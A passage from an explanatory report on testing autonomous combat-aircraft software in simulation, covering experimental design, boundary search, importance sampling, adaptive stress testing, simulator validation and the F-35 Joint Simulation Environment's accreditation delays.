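| Condition set | Jamming | Airliner's identification signal | Intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Working | Together |
| 2 | Off | Failed | Split up |
| 3 | On | Working | Split up |
| 4 | On | Failed | Together |

The full grid has eight sets of conditions, but these four include every pair of settings exactly once, and each setting appears in two of them. Testers can estimate the effect of jamming by comparing the average result of sets 3 and 4 with that of sets 1 and 2. The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. For 20 factors with four settings each, a few dozen sets are enough to include every pair.

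But no set in the table combines jamming, a failed signal and split-up intruders. If the patrol shoots at the airliner only when all three occur, repeating these four sets will never reveal it. Designs that include every triple are larger and can still miss a failure that requires four factors. Random sampling can also miss failures. With 20 factors with four settings each, 1,000 random trials will almost certainly include any particular triple, but have a 38% chance of missing a particular combination of five settings.

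Many factors, such as distance and speed, vary continuously, and a grid wastes trials on them. With five factors, a grid of 1,024 trials covers only four values of each. A Latin hypercube divides each factor's range into 1,024 slices and uses each slice once, in an order shuffled separately for each factor, so the same number of trials covers 1,024 different speeds. Purely random draws are less even. *Rapid Experimentation with Python Considering Optional and Hierarchical Inputs* (2025) warns that they often leave gaps and can make factors rise and fall together. If most of the fast intruders in the trials also flew low, testers couldn't tell whether speed or altitude caused the failures.

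Trials spread evenly over the whole space can still be unevenly spread across the two or three factors that turn out to matter. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) describes designs that reduce this problem by combining Latin hypercubes with arrays like the one above.

The Department of Defense says its regulations require statistical test design, and its guidebook recommends running trials in stages, so that each batch builds on the results of the last. Testers might start with a coarse design over 20 factors, find that five account for most of the failures, and spend the remaining trials on those five. They could then miss a factor that had no effect in the first batch but matters in a combination that batch did not include.

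### Searching for the boundary between success and failure

Running more trials reveals little in parts of the scenario space where the patrol nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Boundary search concentrates trials on the conditions between those parts, where a small change greatly alters the patrol's chance of success.

With one factor, testers can keep halving the range. Suppose the patrol stops intruders flying at 300 metres per second but not at 600. The testers try 450, then 375 or 525, depending on the result. Six steps locate the boundary to within 5 metres per second, while a trial every 5 metres per second would take about 60. (Each step needs enough repeats to average out chance.)

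Repeatedly halving a range of speeds to find where an aircraft starts to fail works only if there is a single boundary between passing and failing, and learned software may not have one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that eight road autopilots did not reliably pass an easier test after passing a harder one. A patrol that stops intruders at 450 metres per second might still fail at 350, perhaps because it chooses a different tactic at that speed, and halving the range would miss this failure.

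With several factors, testers can use a surrogate model, a quick statistical approximation of the simulator. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-output Gaussian Process Regression with Negative Transfer Mitigation*, describe such a method from China's National University of Defense Technology. The program runs an initial set of trials and fits a surrogate that predicts the result at every untried point, along with how uncertain the prediction is. It gives each untried point a score,

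score = (steepness)^g × (uncertainty)^v

then simulates the point with the highest score, refits the surrogate and repeats. Steepness is how fast the predicted result changes around the point. Say point A has a steepness of 4 and an uncertainty of 2, while point B has 1 and 10. With g and v both equal to 1, B wins by 10 to 8, and the program explores a region it knows little about. With g raised to 2, A wins by 32 to 10, and the program refines a boundary it has already found. Jiang and colleagues shift the weights in this way as the search goes on.

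In a test on a simulated group of drones searching an area with obstacles, the improved surrogate found 319 pairs of neighbouring scenarios with clearly different results, and a conventional one found 321. But the conventional surrogate mispredicted parts of the scenario space, so its search concentrated on some regions and took no samples from others. A search can therefore find just as many boundary cases while missing part of the boundary.

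A search can also vary a written description of the scene. In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) used a language model to look for weaknesses in a vision system that detects other aircraft. The model chose among 1,440 combinations of time of day, cloud, background, season and weather, an image generator drew the scene, and the program added a moving aircraft from real recordings. The search found failures faster than random choice when a statistical model sometimes overrode the language model. It worked best when failures followed a pattern, and was liable to miss isolated ones. Because the backgrounds were generated, testers would also have to check that an oddity in the picture hadn't caused the failure.

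Other searches begin with the software's logic. The Department of Defense recommends failure path testing, in which testers deliberately give the software invalid inputs, break its connections and overload its computers to see whether it recovers. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) automates part of this for open-source drone autopilots. One component suggests possible flaws, and another writes simulator tests for them. The system produced a valid test for 46 of 50 suggestions within three attempts. A valid test only checks whether the suspected flaw is real, so 46 is not a count of confirmed flaws.

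### Importance sampling

Boundary search shows where the patrol fails, but not how often it will. Importance sampling estimates the rate of a rare failure by making its causes more common in the trials and then correcting for having done so. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) gives the standard formula:

estimated rate = (1/n) × sum of f(x) × p(x) / q(x) over the n trials

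Here x stands for the conditions of a trial, and f(x) is 1 if the trial ends in failure and 0 otherwise. p(x) is how likely those conditions are in reality, and q(x) is how likely the testers have made them. The ratio p(x) / q(x) is the trial's weight.

Suppose that in one patrol in 1,000, the tracking software swaps the labels of the airliner and an intruder while an approval is pending, and that 2% of these swaps lead to a shot at the airliner. The true rate of such shots is then 2 in 100,000, and 10,000 ordinary random trials have an 82% chance of showing none. The testers instead force a swap in half of the 10,000 trials and give each forced trial a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002. About 100 of the 5,000 forced trials end in a shot at the airliner, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, which is 2 in 100,000. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, a precision that would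 take millions of ordinary trials.

However, the other 5,000 trials have a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or nearly 2. If one of them ended in a shot at the airliner for some other reason, it would add 20 in 100,000 to the estimate, ten times as much as all the swaps together. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this problem for language models. If the sampling neglects a likely route to failure, a few huge weights dominate the estimate or the estimate collapses. If none of the 5,000 trials ends in a shot, they support an upper limit of 60 in 100,000 for failures without a swap, but the patrol's claim requires less than 10 in 100,000. These trials therefore don't support the claim, even though the method has measured the danger from swaps very precisely.

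The testers may not know in advance which conditions to make more common. The cross-entropy method searches for them by running a batch of trials, keeping the ones that came closest to failure, shifting the sampling towards similar conditions, and repeating. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the estimates become less stable when several separate sets of conditions lead to failure. This is likely in air combat, where a fight can go wrong in many ways.

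Importance sampling also depends on knowing p(x). Engineers have good data for airliners. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the encounter models used for testing came from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Nobody has such records of how an enemy's fighters will approach or how often their jamming will make tracks swap. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) says that p(x) is rarely known in realistic tests of autonomous systems. If testers assume that swaps happen in one patrol in 1,000 but the true rate is one in 100, they will underestimate the danger from swaps by a factor of ten, however many trials they run. The most defensible result is therefore a conditional one, such as "2% of swaps lead to a shot at the airliner", which a commander can combine with the latest evidence on how often swaps occur.

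### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures happen only when events occur in a particular order, such as a lost message, then a turn by the friendly fighter, then a burst of radar noise. Adaptive stress testing searches for such sequences by treating the environment as an opponent. A learning algorithm chooses the disturbances at each step to search for the most likely sequence that makes the system fail.

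Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out the method. For the patrol, it would work like this:

1. The algorithm chooses the next second's disturbances, such as radar errors, lost messages and the friendly fighter's turns.
2. The simulator moves forward one second, with the real mission software responding to them.
3. The algorithm receives the logarithm of the disturbances' probability as a reward. This is a negative number, and it is more negative for less likely disturbances.
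4. If the trial ends in a shot at the airliner, the algorithm receives a fixed bonus. If it ends without one, the algorithm loses points according to how far the trial was from such a shot.
5. The algorithm adjusts its choices and starts again, often thousands of times.

Because the rewards use logarithms, they add up to the log probability of the whole sequence. Three independent disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 10, have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000 and score −6.9. A single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 10,000 scores −9.2. If both lead to failure, the algorithm ranks the sequence of three ordinary disturbances higher. Without the log probability term, it would mostly find absurd cases, such as a friendly fighter deliberately flying into the missile's path.

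The distance in the fourth step gives the algorithm something to improve before it has found any failure. If the failure is a shot at the airliner, testers might use the missile's closest approach to the airliner as the distance. A poor choice of distance can misdirect the search, for example towards patrols that fly very near the airliner but never fire.

The algorithm doesn't need access to the software's internal workings, so it suits mission software that a company delivers without source code. In one version of the method, the algorithm controls only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, and the same seeds always reproduce the same failure.

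#### The collision avoidance experiments

Lee and colleagues tried the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted an encounter as a failure if two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The algorithm controlled what the pilots did when they were not following the system's instructions.

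The search found failures from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. Random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. In a typical failure, the aircraft crossed in height during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the other one. Most failures combined several causes. The researchers judged many of them very unlikely in practice, and concluded that designers might reasonably leave some unfixed, because preventing them would cause more unnecessary warnings.

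#### Later work

The first adaptive stress testing experiments used tree search, which explores possible sequences of disturbances and concentrates on the most promising branches. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning discovered more likely failures than tree search did, with less computation. Engineers have since applied adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships.

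In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck, whose software fails far less often than the research programs in most earlier studies. They simulated a car cutting in front of the truck and added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. The truck never hit the car in 2,000 random trials. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 trials. A second method, which trains a network similar to an image generator to produce increasingly dangerous errors, caused nine collisions in 300 trials.

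The method that found far fewer collisions was arguably just as useful. Its position errors were much more likely to occur, and its collisions were more varied. Adaptive stress testing tended to repeat one pattern of failure, so its hundreds of collisions may represent only a few faults. The researchers also checked whether the truck could have stopped. Avoiding four of the nine collisions would have required harder braking than the truck was capable of, but better planning might have prevented the other five. Testers of the patrol need the same check, because some missiles can't be evaded with any software.

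Unlike a truck on a motorway, a combat aircraft has an enemy who will choose disturbances deliberately, including some that are hard to notice. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) searches for false sensor data that ruin a drone's mission without triggering its fault monitors. For the patrol, this could be a false GPS signal that drifts too slowly to raise an alarm but eventually takes the aircraft out of its box. Random noise would almost never produce such attacks, so when testers search for them, they should replace the probability term with a limit on what the enemy can do.

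### What a search says about the failure rate

In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. People easily confuse them because all three can produce a percentage.

For example, the search found a failure from 18% of the two-aircraft starting positions. A later version of ACAS X, tested on nearly six million random encounters from the same encounter model, failed in 0.017% of them. The software had changed in between, but the figures differ a thousandfold mainly because the 18% counts every starting position from which the search found any path to failure, however improbable. Similarly, the truck's 94.6% measures how well the algorithm had learned to cause collisions. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial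 RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that probabilities from accelerated testing can mislead.

Testers can't infer the overall failure rate from the most likely failure alone. The most likely sequence of events leading to failure might have a probability of 1 in 10 million, while a million other such sequences, each ten times less likely, add up to 1 in 100. To estimate the rate, they need random sampling, or importance sampling guided by what the search found.

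When a search finds a failure, anyone can replay it, and if the simulator is right about the events involved, that one example disproves the claim that the failure can't happen. An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues say that when their algorithm returns a path without a failure, they can't tell whether no failure was reachable from that starting position or the algorithm missed one. Mathematical verification can prove that a model contains no failures of a certain kind, but a large system usually has to be simplified first.

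Testers can make an unsuccessful search more informative by planting faults. They might prepare ten altered copies of the patrol software, including one that ignores a lost link while evading a missile, and run the same search on each. Finding nothing in the real software is mildly reassuring if the search found nine of the ten planted faults, but means very little if it found only two. The planted faults should vary in kind, because a search that is good at finding timing errors may be poor at finding swapped labels.

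### Many aircraft with the same software

The zero-failure bound assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose 3,000 clean trials consist of 30 scenarios, each repeated 100 times with fresh radar noise. If the patrol's failures depend on the scenario and hardly at all on the noise, the testers have in effect run 30 trials. The limit is then about 10%, not 0.1%. For cases in between, a rough formula is

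effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of repeats per scenario and r is the correlation between results from the same scenario. Even with r at only 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth about 275, and the limit is about 1.1%.

Decisions within one trial depend on each other even more strongly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), a study of self-driving software, calls independence between successive decisions "only approximate, at best". If a patrol makes 3,000 decisions about one mislabelled airliner, they don't count as 3,000 independent tests. The paper also shows that records without enough detail can make unreliable software look safe, even when analysts try to use them cautiously. For example, a log that only counts four wrong decisions in 50,000 doesn't show whether the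 patrol held fire needlessly or made the far more serious error of firing at the wrong aircraft.

Dependence between failures also matters after the aircraft enter service. Suppose each of 500 aircraft has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about five aircraft fail each day, and twenty practically never do. But the aircraft run identical software, so a signal that confuses one could confuse them all. If such a signal causes the failures and is present on one day in 100, all 500 aircraft fail on that day and none fail on the others. The average is still five a day, and testing one aircraft at a time would show a 1% failure rate in both cases. An enemy who discovers the signal can also use it every day.

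Lee and colleagues found a failure of this kind in their three-aircraft encounters. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, using messages to assign one to climb and the other to descend. When one of three aircraft receives conflicting messages, it normally stays level while the others fly around it. In the encounters the search found, all three received conflicting messages, and the system gave all three the same climb rate to follow. The aircraft kept converging without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem, which no test with two aircraft could have revealed.

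The trials should therefore cover the whole patrol, with every aircraft running the real software and exchanging real messages. The simulator should also apply some disturbances, such as a false GPS signal, to all the aircraft at once, because drawing each aircraft's faults separately makes simultaneous failures look almost impossible. An air force could reduce the risk of such failures by flying software from two companies in one formation, though software trained in the same simulator may share weaknesses.

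### Retesting after each fix

Trials stop being independent evidence when developers use them to improve the software. Suppose the patrol fails in 12 of 3,000 scenarios. The developers fix all 12 failures and rerun the same 3,000 scenarios, this time without a failure. The zero-failure formula now gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. But if the fixes help in few other situations, 3,000 new scenarios will produce about 12 failures again.

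Testing each version on new scenarios solves only part of the problem, because a version can still pass by luck. Suppose the true rate of prohibited events is 1 in 1,000 and none of the fixes improves it. Each version has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 new trials without a prohibited event, so the chance that at least one of five versions does so is 90%. If the air force fields the first version that passes and looks only at its final 1,000 trials, it will probably mistake luck for improvement. Testers should report the results for every version and decide in advance how many trials the last one must complete without a prohibited event.

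The Department of Defense recommends adding past failures to a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that every new version has to pass. The suite shows whether a known fault has come back, but it doesn't measure the overall failure rate. To estimate that rate, testers need scenarios that the developers have not seen. Once developers learn the details of a failure in one of these scenarios, that scenario belongs in the regression suite.

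Retesting is slow. The designers of ACAS X spent 15 months alternating between simulated tests and adjustments. Strictly, results apply only to the version that produced them, although statistical models can transfer some confidence to a new version if it is known to be no worse than the old one. That assumption may be reasonable after a small change to a hand-written rule, but it is hard to justify after retraining a neural network, because retraining can change the network's behaviour in any situation, including those where it used to succeed.

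Testers can search directly for such changes by running the old and new versions side by side and rewarding the algorithm for disturbances that make only the new one fail. Lee and colleagues used this method to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. ACAS X was safer on average in large random tests, but it sometimes warned later than TCAS, and in some encounters that delay led to a near collision that TCAS avoided.

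## Checking the simulator against measurements

All of these trials measure how the patrol software performs in a simulator. To learn what the results imply about real fights, testers have to compare the simulator with measurements of real aircraft, radars and missiles. Such measurements are scarce, which usually limits what testers can claim more than a lack of computing time does.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

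The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines three parts of this work. Verification checks that a simulator matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for a specific use. Accreditation is the official certification that the simulator is acceptable for that use. If the specification calls for a missile that flies at constant speed, a program that simulates one correctly passes verification. It fails validation for long-range shots, because real missiles slow down. An official could still accredit it for rehearsing how a commander approves targets, because the missile's speed hardly matters there.

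The procedure starts with a statement of the intended use, including the problem to be solved, how the simulator will run and what kind of results it will produce. For example, "estimating how often the patrol holds the boundary, from 1,000 random trials in each condition, to help decide whether to field it" is specific enough to check, while "testing the patrol" is too vague.

Testers then choose which quantities have to match, and how closely. For holding the boundary, these might be the distance at which the radar detects an intruder, the missile's flight time and the aircraft's turn rate. Testers can set a tolerance by changing a quantity in the simulator and seeing how much the success rate changes. If missiles that take 5% longer to arrive lower the rate from 92% to 91%, a 5% error is tolerable, but it isn't if the rate falls to 84%. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation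 Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires testers to set these criteria at the beginning. Otherwise they could look at the errors first and then declare them acceptable.

The next step is to gather reference data from laboratory tests, flights, live shots, training or combat. The manual calls for live data from conditions that match the simulated ones and cover as much of the intended use as possible. For models of foreign forces, the Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on validity.

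Finally, testers compare the two sets of results, estimate the error and record where others may use the simulator. The record must also identify the simulator's version, the data's sources and dates, the known limitations and who made the decision. Part of a record for the invented boundary patrol might look like this.

| Intended use | Reference data | Accredited for | Not accredited for |
|---|---|---|---|
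| How often the patrol holds the boundary | 40 radar flights and 12 missile shots | Intruders at heights of 5 to 12 km, without jamming | Low-flying intruders; jamming |
| How often it leaves its airspace | 60 flights with hard turns | Winds up to 40 metres per second | More than five minutes without GPS |
| Whether it holds fire when the link is lost | Message logs from 30 hours of flight | Accidental dropouts of up to two minutes | Longer dropouts; jamming |

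To pass, the patrol has to hold the boundary in 75% of trials with jamming. With this record, the testers can run those trials and learn from them, but they can't yet use the results as evidence that the patrol passes.

These rules apply to any military simulator. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems lists the instruction among the policies testers must consider, and recommends validating models with test data.

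### The discrepancy between a model and reality

Statisticians describe the relation between a simulator and a measurement with a simple equation:

measurement = model output + discrepancy + noise

Noise is random variation that averages out over many measurements. The discrepancy is the model's error, which stays the same however often testers repeat the measurement under the same conditions. Suppose a simulated missile covers 20 kilometres in 27.4 seconds. Sixteen real shots take 28.8 seconds on average, and each timing has a typical random error of 0.4 seconds. The random error in the average is then about 0.2 seconds either way, so the discrepancy is between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds.

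Testers can remove a discrepancy by adjusting the model, but they may adjust the wrong part. Suppose the hypothetical missile from the section on modelling is coasting level at a height of ten kilometres. The simulated missile starts its coast at 1,000 metres per second and the real one at 950, because the simulated motor is too strong. The drag model is correct, but the testers don't know this and raise the drag coefficient from 0.50 to 0.58, which makes the flight times match at that height. At five kilometres, where the air is denser, the original model made the same flight 1.9 seconds too short, and the adjusted model makes it 2.0 seconds too long.

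The testers chose the drag coefficient to fit shots at ten kilometres, so more shots at that height would not reveal the mistake. The Department of Defense's manual therefore forbids validating a simulator with data that engineers used to create, fit or train it.

Testers can also leave the model unchanged and estimate the discrepancy separately, for example by measuring it at several heights and fitting a smooth curve. They then add the curve's value at the relevant height to each simulated result. This correction is usually accurate between the measured heights, but it is a guess outside that range.

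### How little twenty live fights can show

In the previous section, 1,000 simulated trials with jamming gave a success rate of 62%, with a sampling error of about 3 percentage points. Suppose the air force can fly 20 such fights with real aircraft. Around a rate of 62%, the same formula gives

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 20) ≈ 0.21

The interval runs from 41% to 83%, so the live fights would be consistent with a simulator prediction of either 45% or 80%. Reducing the error to 5 points would take about 360 live fights, or nearly a year and a half at one fight a day, 250 days a year.

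Testers can calculate in advance how likely they are to detect a bad simulator. The manual recommends this calculation, called a power analysis, for deciding how much live data is enough. Suppose the simulator predicts that the patrol will hold the boundary in 75% of fights, just enough to pass, but the true rate is 62%. The testers decide to reject the simulator if the patrol holds the boundary in 11 or fewer of the 20 live fights, which would happen only 4% of the time if the prediction were right. With a true rate of 62%, they would reject it only 33% of the time. They would need about 75 fights to detect the error 80% of the time.

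Comparing only wins and losses wastes the many other measurements a live fight produces. If detection distances typically vary by 6 kilometres from one fight to the next, the average from 20 fights will usually be within about 3 kilometres of the true average. That is precise enough to reveal the error if a simulated radar detects intruders at 100 kilometres on average and the real one detects them at 92. Testers can also feed the recorded flight paths into the simulator and compare the simulated radar's tracks with the real ones at each moment, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether the pilots and the software would have made the same choices again.

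### Why a small mismatch can undermine a claim about rare events

A simulator that is slightly wrong may be good enough for estimating a success rate near 90% and useless for showing that something happens less than once in 1,000 fights. The total variation distance makes this precise. It is the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event. For a list of separate outcomes, it is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

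distance = ½ × sum of |real probability − simulated probability|

Here is an invented comparison for the patrol, with the real probabilities assumed to be known.

| Outcome | Simulated | Real | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intruders turn back | 60% | 57% | 3 points |
| The patrol shoots them down | 30% | 31% | 1 point |
| An intruder crosses | 10% | 12% | 2 points |

The distance is half of 6, or 3 percentage points. The real and simulated probabilities of holding the boundary, 88% and 90%, differ by 2 points, which is less than that distance. The table leaves out all other details of a fight, such as whether an aircraft left its box. Including them in the outcomes could only increase the distance or leave it unchanged.

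Suppose testers somehow knew that the distance for complete fights was 1%. The real rate of any prohibited event would then be at most the simulated rate plus 1%. After 3,000 clean simulated trials, the limit on the simulated rate is 0.1%, so the limit on the real rate is 1.1%. After three million clean trials, the limit on the real rate is 1.0001%. More runs can't bring it below 1%, so they can't establish the claim that an aircraft leaves the box in fewer than one patrol in 1,000. That would require a distance below 0.1%.

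This worst case happens only if the whole mismatch concerns aircraft leaving the box. The mismatch might instead come from an error in fuel consumption that doesn't affect where they fly. Testers can therefore make a narrower argument by listing what could push an aircraft out of the box, such as wind, slow rolling and navigation drift, and checking that the simulator models each one accurately or makes it slightly too severe. This is usually much more practical than bounding the total mismatch, but it depends on the list being complete.

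If no possible fight is more than twice as likely in reality as in the simulator, then no event is either. A rare event with a simulated rate of 1 in 10,000 would then have a real rate of at most 1 in 5,000. But this limit does not hold if anything happens in reality that the simulator never produces, such as a crash in the real radar's software.

A small number of live fights alone can't rule out such surprises. If something happens in 1% of real fights and never in the simulator, 20 live fights have an 82% chance of missing it. Catching rarer events takes thousands of live fights, and testers who could fly that many could test the patrol's airspace claim directly, without the simulator.

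### Why matching parts do not guarantee a matching fight

Testers usually validate a simulator one part at a time, because measuring a radar is much easier than staging a battle. Small errors in the parts can add up, for example when two fighters close at 600 metres per second and the tolerance for each part is 20%.

| Part of the engagement | Simulator | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at detection | 100 km | 95 km |
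| Time to identify the target | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Time for the commander to approve it | 10 seconds | 12 seconds |
| **Distance when the patrol can fire** | **82 km** | **74.6 km** |

Every part passes. But if the opponent fires at 78 kilometres, the patrol shoots first in the simulator and second in reality.

The software also determines the conditions in which each part has to work. Engineers may have measured the radar only in steady flight, while a learned policy turns hard after every launch and keeps its target at the edge of the radar's view. The radar model can therefore match every measurement and still be wrong during the maneuvers that determine the outcome of a fight.

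The manual also warns that accredited models can give incorrect results when connected if they are built on different assumptions about inputs and outputs. Suppose a radar model reports where a target was half a second ago, and the tracking model treats that as the target's current position. Each model can pass its own tests, but a target flying at 300 metres per second will appear 150 metres from its true position.

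Matching the outcome of whole fights isn't enough either, because errors can cancel. A simulator whose radar is too good and whose missiles are too weak may predict the right success rate. Heavy jamming shrinks the radar's advantage but leaves the missile error, so the prediction becomes too low. When live data are scarce, the manual suggests validating each part of the model separately, along with every connection between parts. Even a few complete live fights help, because they may expose a connection that nobody thought to check.

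### Conditions without live data

The manual allows testers to accredit a simulator only for the conditions in which they have validated it. They can sometimes use a physical law to extend these conditions. For example, if the simulated radar matches measurements at 60 and 80 kilometres, the radar range equation is a good reason to trust it at 100. No comparable law predicts how the tracking software will respond to a new jammer. In such cases, the manual suggests comparisons with more detailed models, sensitivity studies and expert review, but says that a lack of live data may prevent accreditation.

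Combinations of conditions are easy to overlook. A radar model that is accurate for low-flying aircraft without jamming and for high-flying aircraft with jamming could still be wrong for low-flying aircraft with jamming, because the radar then has to separate the target from both ground echoes and jamming.

A new version of the mission software can also fly the aircraft outside the conditions in which the simulator was validated, even if the simulator hasn't changed. Suppose the old version always flew above five kilometres, but retraining teaches the new one to dive to one kilometre when an opponent fires. The validation record for the patrol doesn't cover those dives. Testers can detect this by logging height, speed and other conditions in every trial and reporting how much of each fight took place outside the record. If most of the new version's extra wins involve low dives, testers need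 flight data from that height before they can trust the improvement.

### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

The US military's experience with the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) shows how difficult it is to check a simulator against measurements for a single crewed fighter. F-35 pilots fly in cockpit simulators inside domed displays at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. Software called "F-35-in-a-Box" simulates the aircraft, and other models simulate the surroundings, the weapons and the enemy.

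The Pentagon's test ranges lacked the dense defences and latest threat systems that the required scenarios included, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the fiscal 2022 report by its operational test office, DOT&E. The test plan therefore put 64 trials, or 42% of the mission trials, in the simulator. The F-35 also flew 89 mission trials in the open air and took part in 75 live weapon events, according to testimony by Schmidt (2024), then the office's director.

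#### Delays and validation

The Department of Defense had hoped to decide on full-rate production of the F-35 in December 2019 (Navy Times, 2023), but it needed the results of the simulated trials first. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), says that in August 2020 the programme office found that the simulator did not fully represent the aircraft. Testers could not use it again until engineers had fixed it. A preliminary analysis by Carnegie Mellon, Johns Hopkins and the Georgia Tech Research Institute did find the project feasible, according to Defense Daily's *Lack of F-35 Full-Rate Production Decision*.

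The department kept buying aircraft in the meantime. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022) warned that the department planned to buy up to 152 a year and would have bought about a third of the planned fleet before the production decision. Any fault found in the trials would then cost more to fix, because more aircraft would already have it. GAO attributed the delay in the production decision largely to the simulator.

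The validation team checked the simulator's components first. By 19 October 2022, the accrediting authority had rated 74% of the component packages as likely to pass, and the team was starting to check whether the models interacted correctly. A week later, only two "must-fix" deficiencies remained, but DOT&E warned that further validation would probably uncover more problems. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2023 says that new discoveries continued to delay the trials.

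The F-35's executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. The simulator still had 65 deficiencies against its requirements, including some in the models of the aircraft, the battlespace and the threats. The test office assessed the measures to limit their effects and judged that the testing would be adequate. The office may well have been right, since a deficiency in one model may not affect every mission. But its annual report gives no measured error for any of the deficiencies, so outsiders can't check the judgement.

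#### The 64 trials and the production decision

Pilots completed the trials on 21 September 2023, according to Military Times (2023). Eleven were defensive missions against enemy aircraft, 22 were defences against cruise missiles, and 31 were combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences. All three versions of the F-35 took part.

The trials were not meant to establish the rate of rare events, and there were too few of them to do so. Even if the F-35s had succeeded in all 11 defensive missions, the true failure rate could have been as high as 24%, using the zero-failure formula from the previous section. The trials could reveal a serious weakness in a typical mission, or give experienced testers good reason to believe there was none.

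The test office (DOT&E) delivered a classified report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March. The simulator had delayed the formal decision by years, although production continued throughout. DOT&E's public report for fiscal 2024 omits the results on combat effectiveness. In an article carried by Deccan Herald (2024), Tom Christie, who led the office from 2001 to 2005, called it unusual to classify the entire February report.

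The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, obtained a redacted copy of the report with the conclusions blacked out. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* argues that Congress had too little time and access to question the decision. Its criticisms mainly concern reliability, logistics, stealth and the gun, but it also quotes a finding relevant to the simulator. No F-35A in the sorties covered met the stealth signature requirements. If the simulated F-35As had the intended signature, they were harder to detect than the aircraft that flew. The published passages don't establish which signature the simulator used.

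#### Keeping the simulator valid

Each new version of the F-35's software needs a matching version of F-35-in-a-Box, and the models have fallen behind. The 30R08 aircraft software first flew in December 2021. In 2024, the test office, DOT&E, expected the matching simulator model to be accredited in fiscal 2026. A year later, its *F-35 Lightning II* moved the expected date to early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The office also called it "unacceptable" that the programme had contracted for only one more model after the following year's release. Licensing problems with F-35-in-a-Box had already slowed the work. The manual for operational testers now tells programmes to secure the government's access to such tools in their contracts.

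Validation data are also hard to obtain. The Open-Air Battle Shaping system records mock battles between real aircraft, assesses their simulated shots and removes aircraft that would have been destroyed. Schmidt told Congress that its data were essential for validating the JSE, but that fully connecting the F-22 and F-35 to it remained a challenge. In fiscal 2025, the test office still doubted that enough properly equipped F-35s would be available. It also complained that nobody had measured the F-35's radar signature in flight since the initial operational tests. Without new measurements, testers can't tell whether a simulated signature still matches aircraft that have spent years in service.

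For an uncrewed aircraft, the simulator can run the real mission software, so the software doesn't need a model. But any update to the aircraft's radar, datalinks or flight controls can put the models of those systems out of date.

### Simulated CCAs in the Joint Simulation Environment

The exercise mentioned in the introduction, in which F-35 pilots commanded simulated CCAs from tablets, took place in the JSE. The US Navy's Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) announced it in January 2026 in *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics*, which describes a demonstration of how simulation can help develop tactics for F-35s and uncrewed aircraft. The pilots faced complex threats and used guided missiles and advanced communications.

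This tested pilots' tactics rather than autonomy. The announcement doesn't identify any mission software being tested, and it reports no success rates, prohibited events or comparisons between the simulated CCAs and real ones. The simulated aircraft may have followed simple scripts, which would be enough to find out whether a pilot can direct several of them while flying a fighter. The 2023 accreditation doesn't validate the simulated CCAs either, because it covered the F-35's operational test and not the behaviour of uncrewed aircraft.

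To test the autonomy in the same facility, the Navy would have to run the mission software that the real aircraft will carry, validate the models of the aircraft's sensors and datalinks, and score the software's decisions separately from the pilots'. The JSE would be well suited to the human side of this test. According to NAVAIR, pilots can fly more sorties there in a week than on open-air ranges in a year. Testers could use some of those sorties to measure how long a busy pilot takes to answer a request to fire, and how often the answer is wrong. They could then give the simulated pilot those delays and error rates, instead of having it always reply correctly in two seconds.

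## How predicted air combat has differed from real air combat

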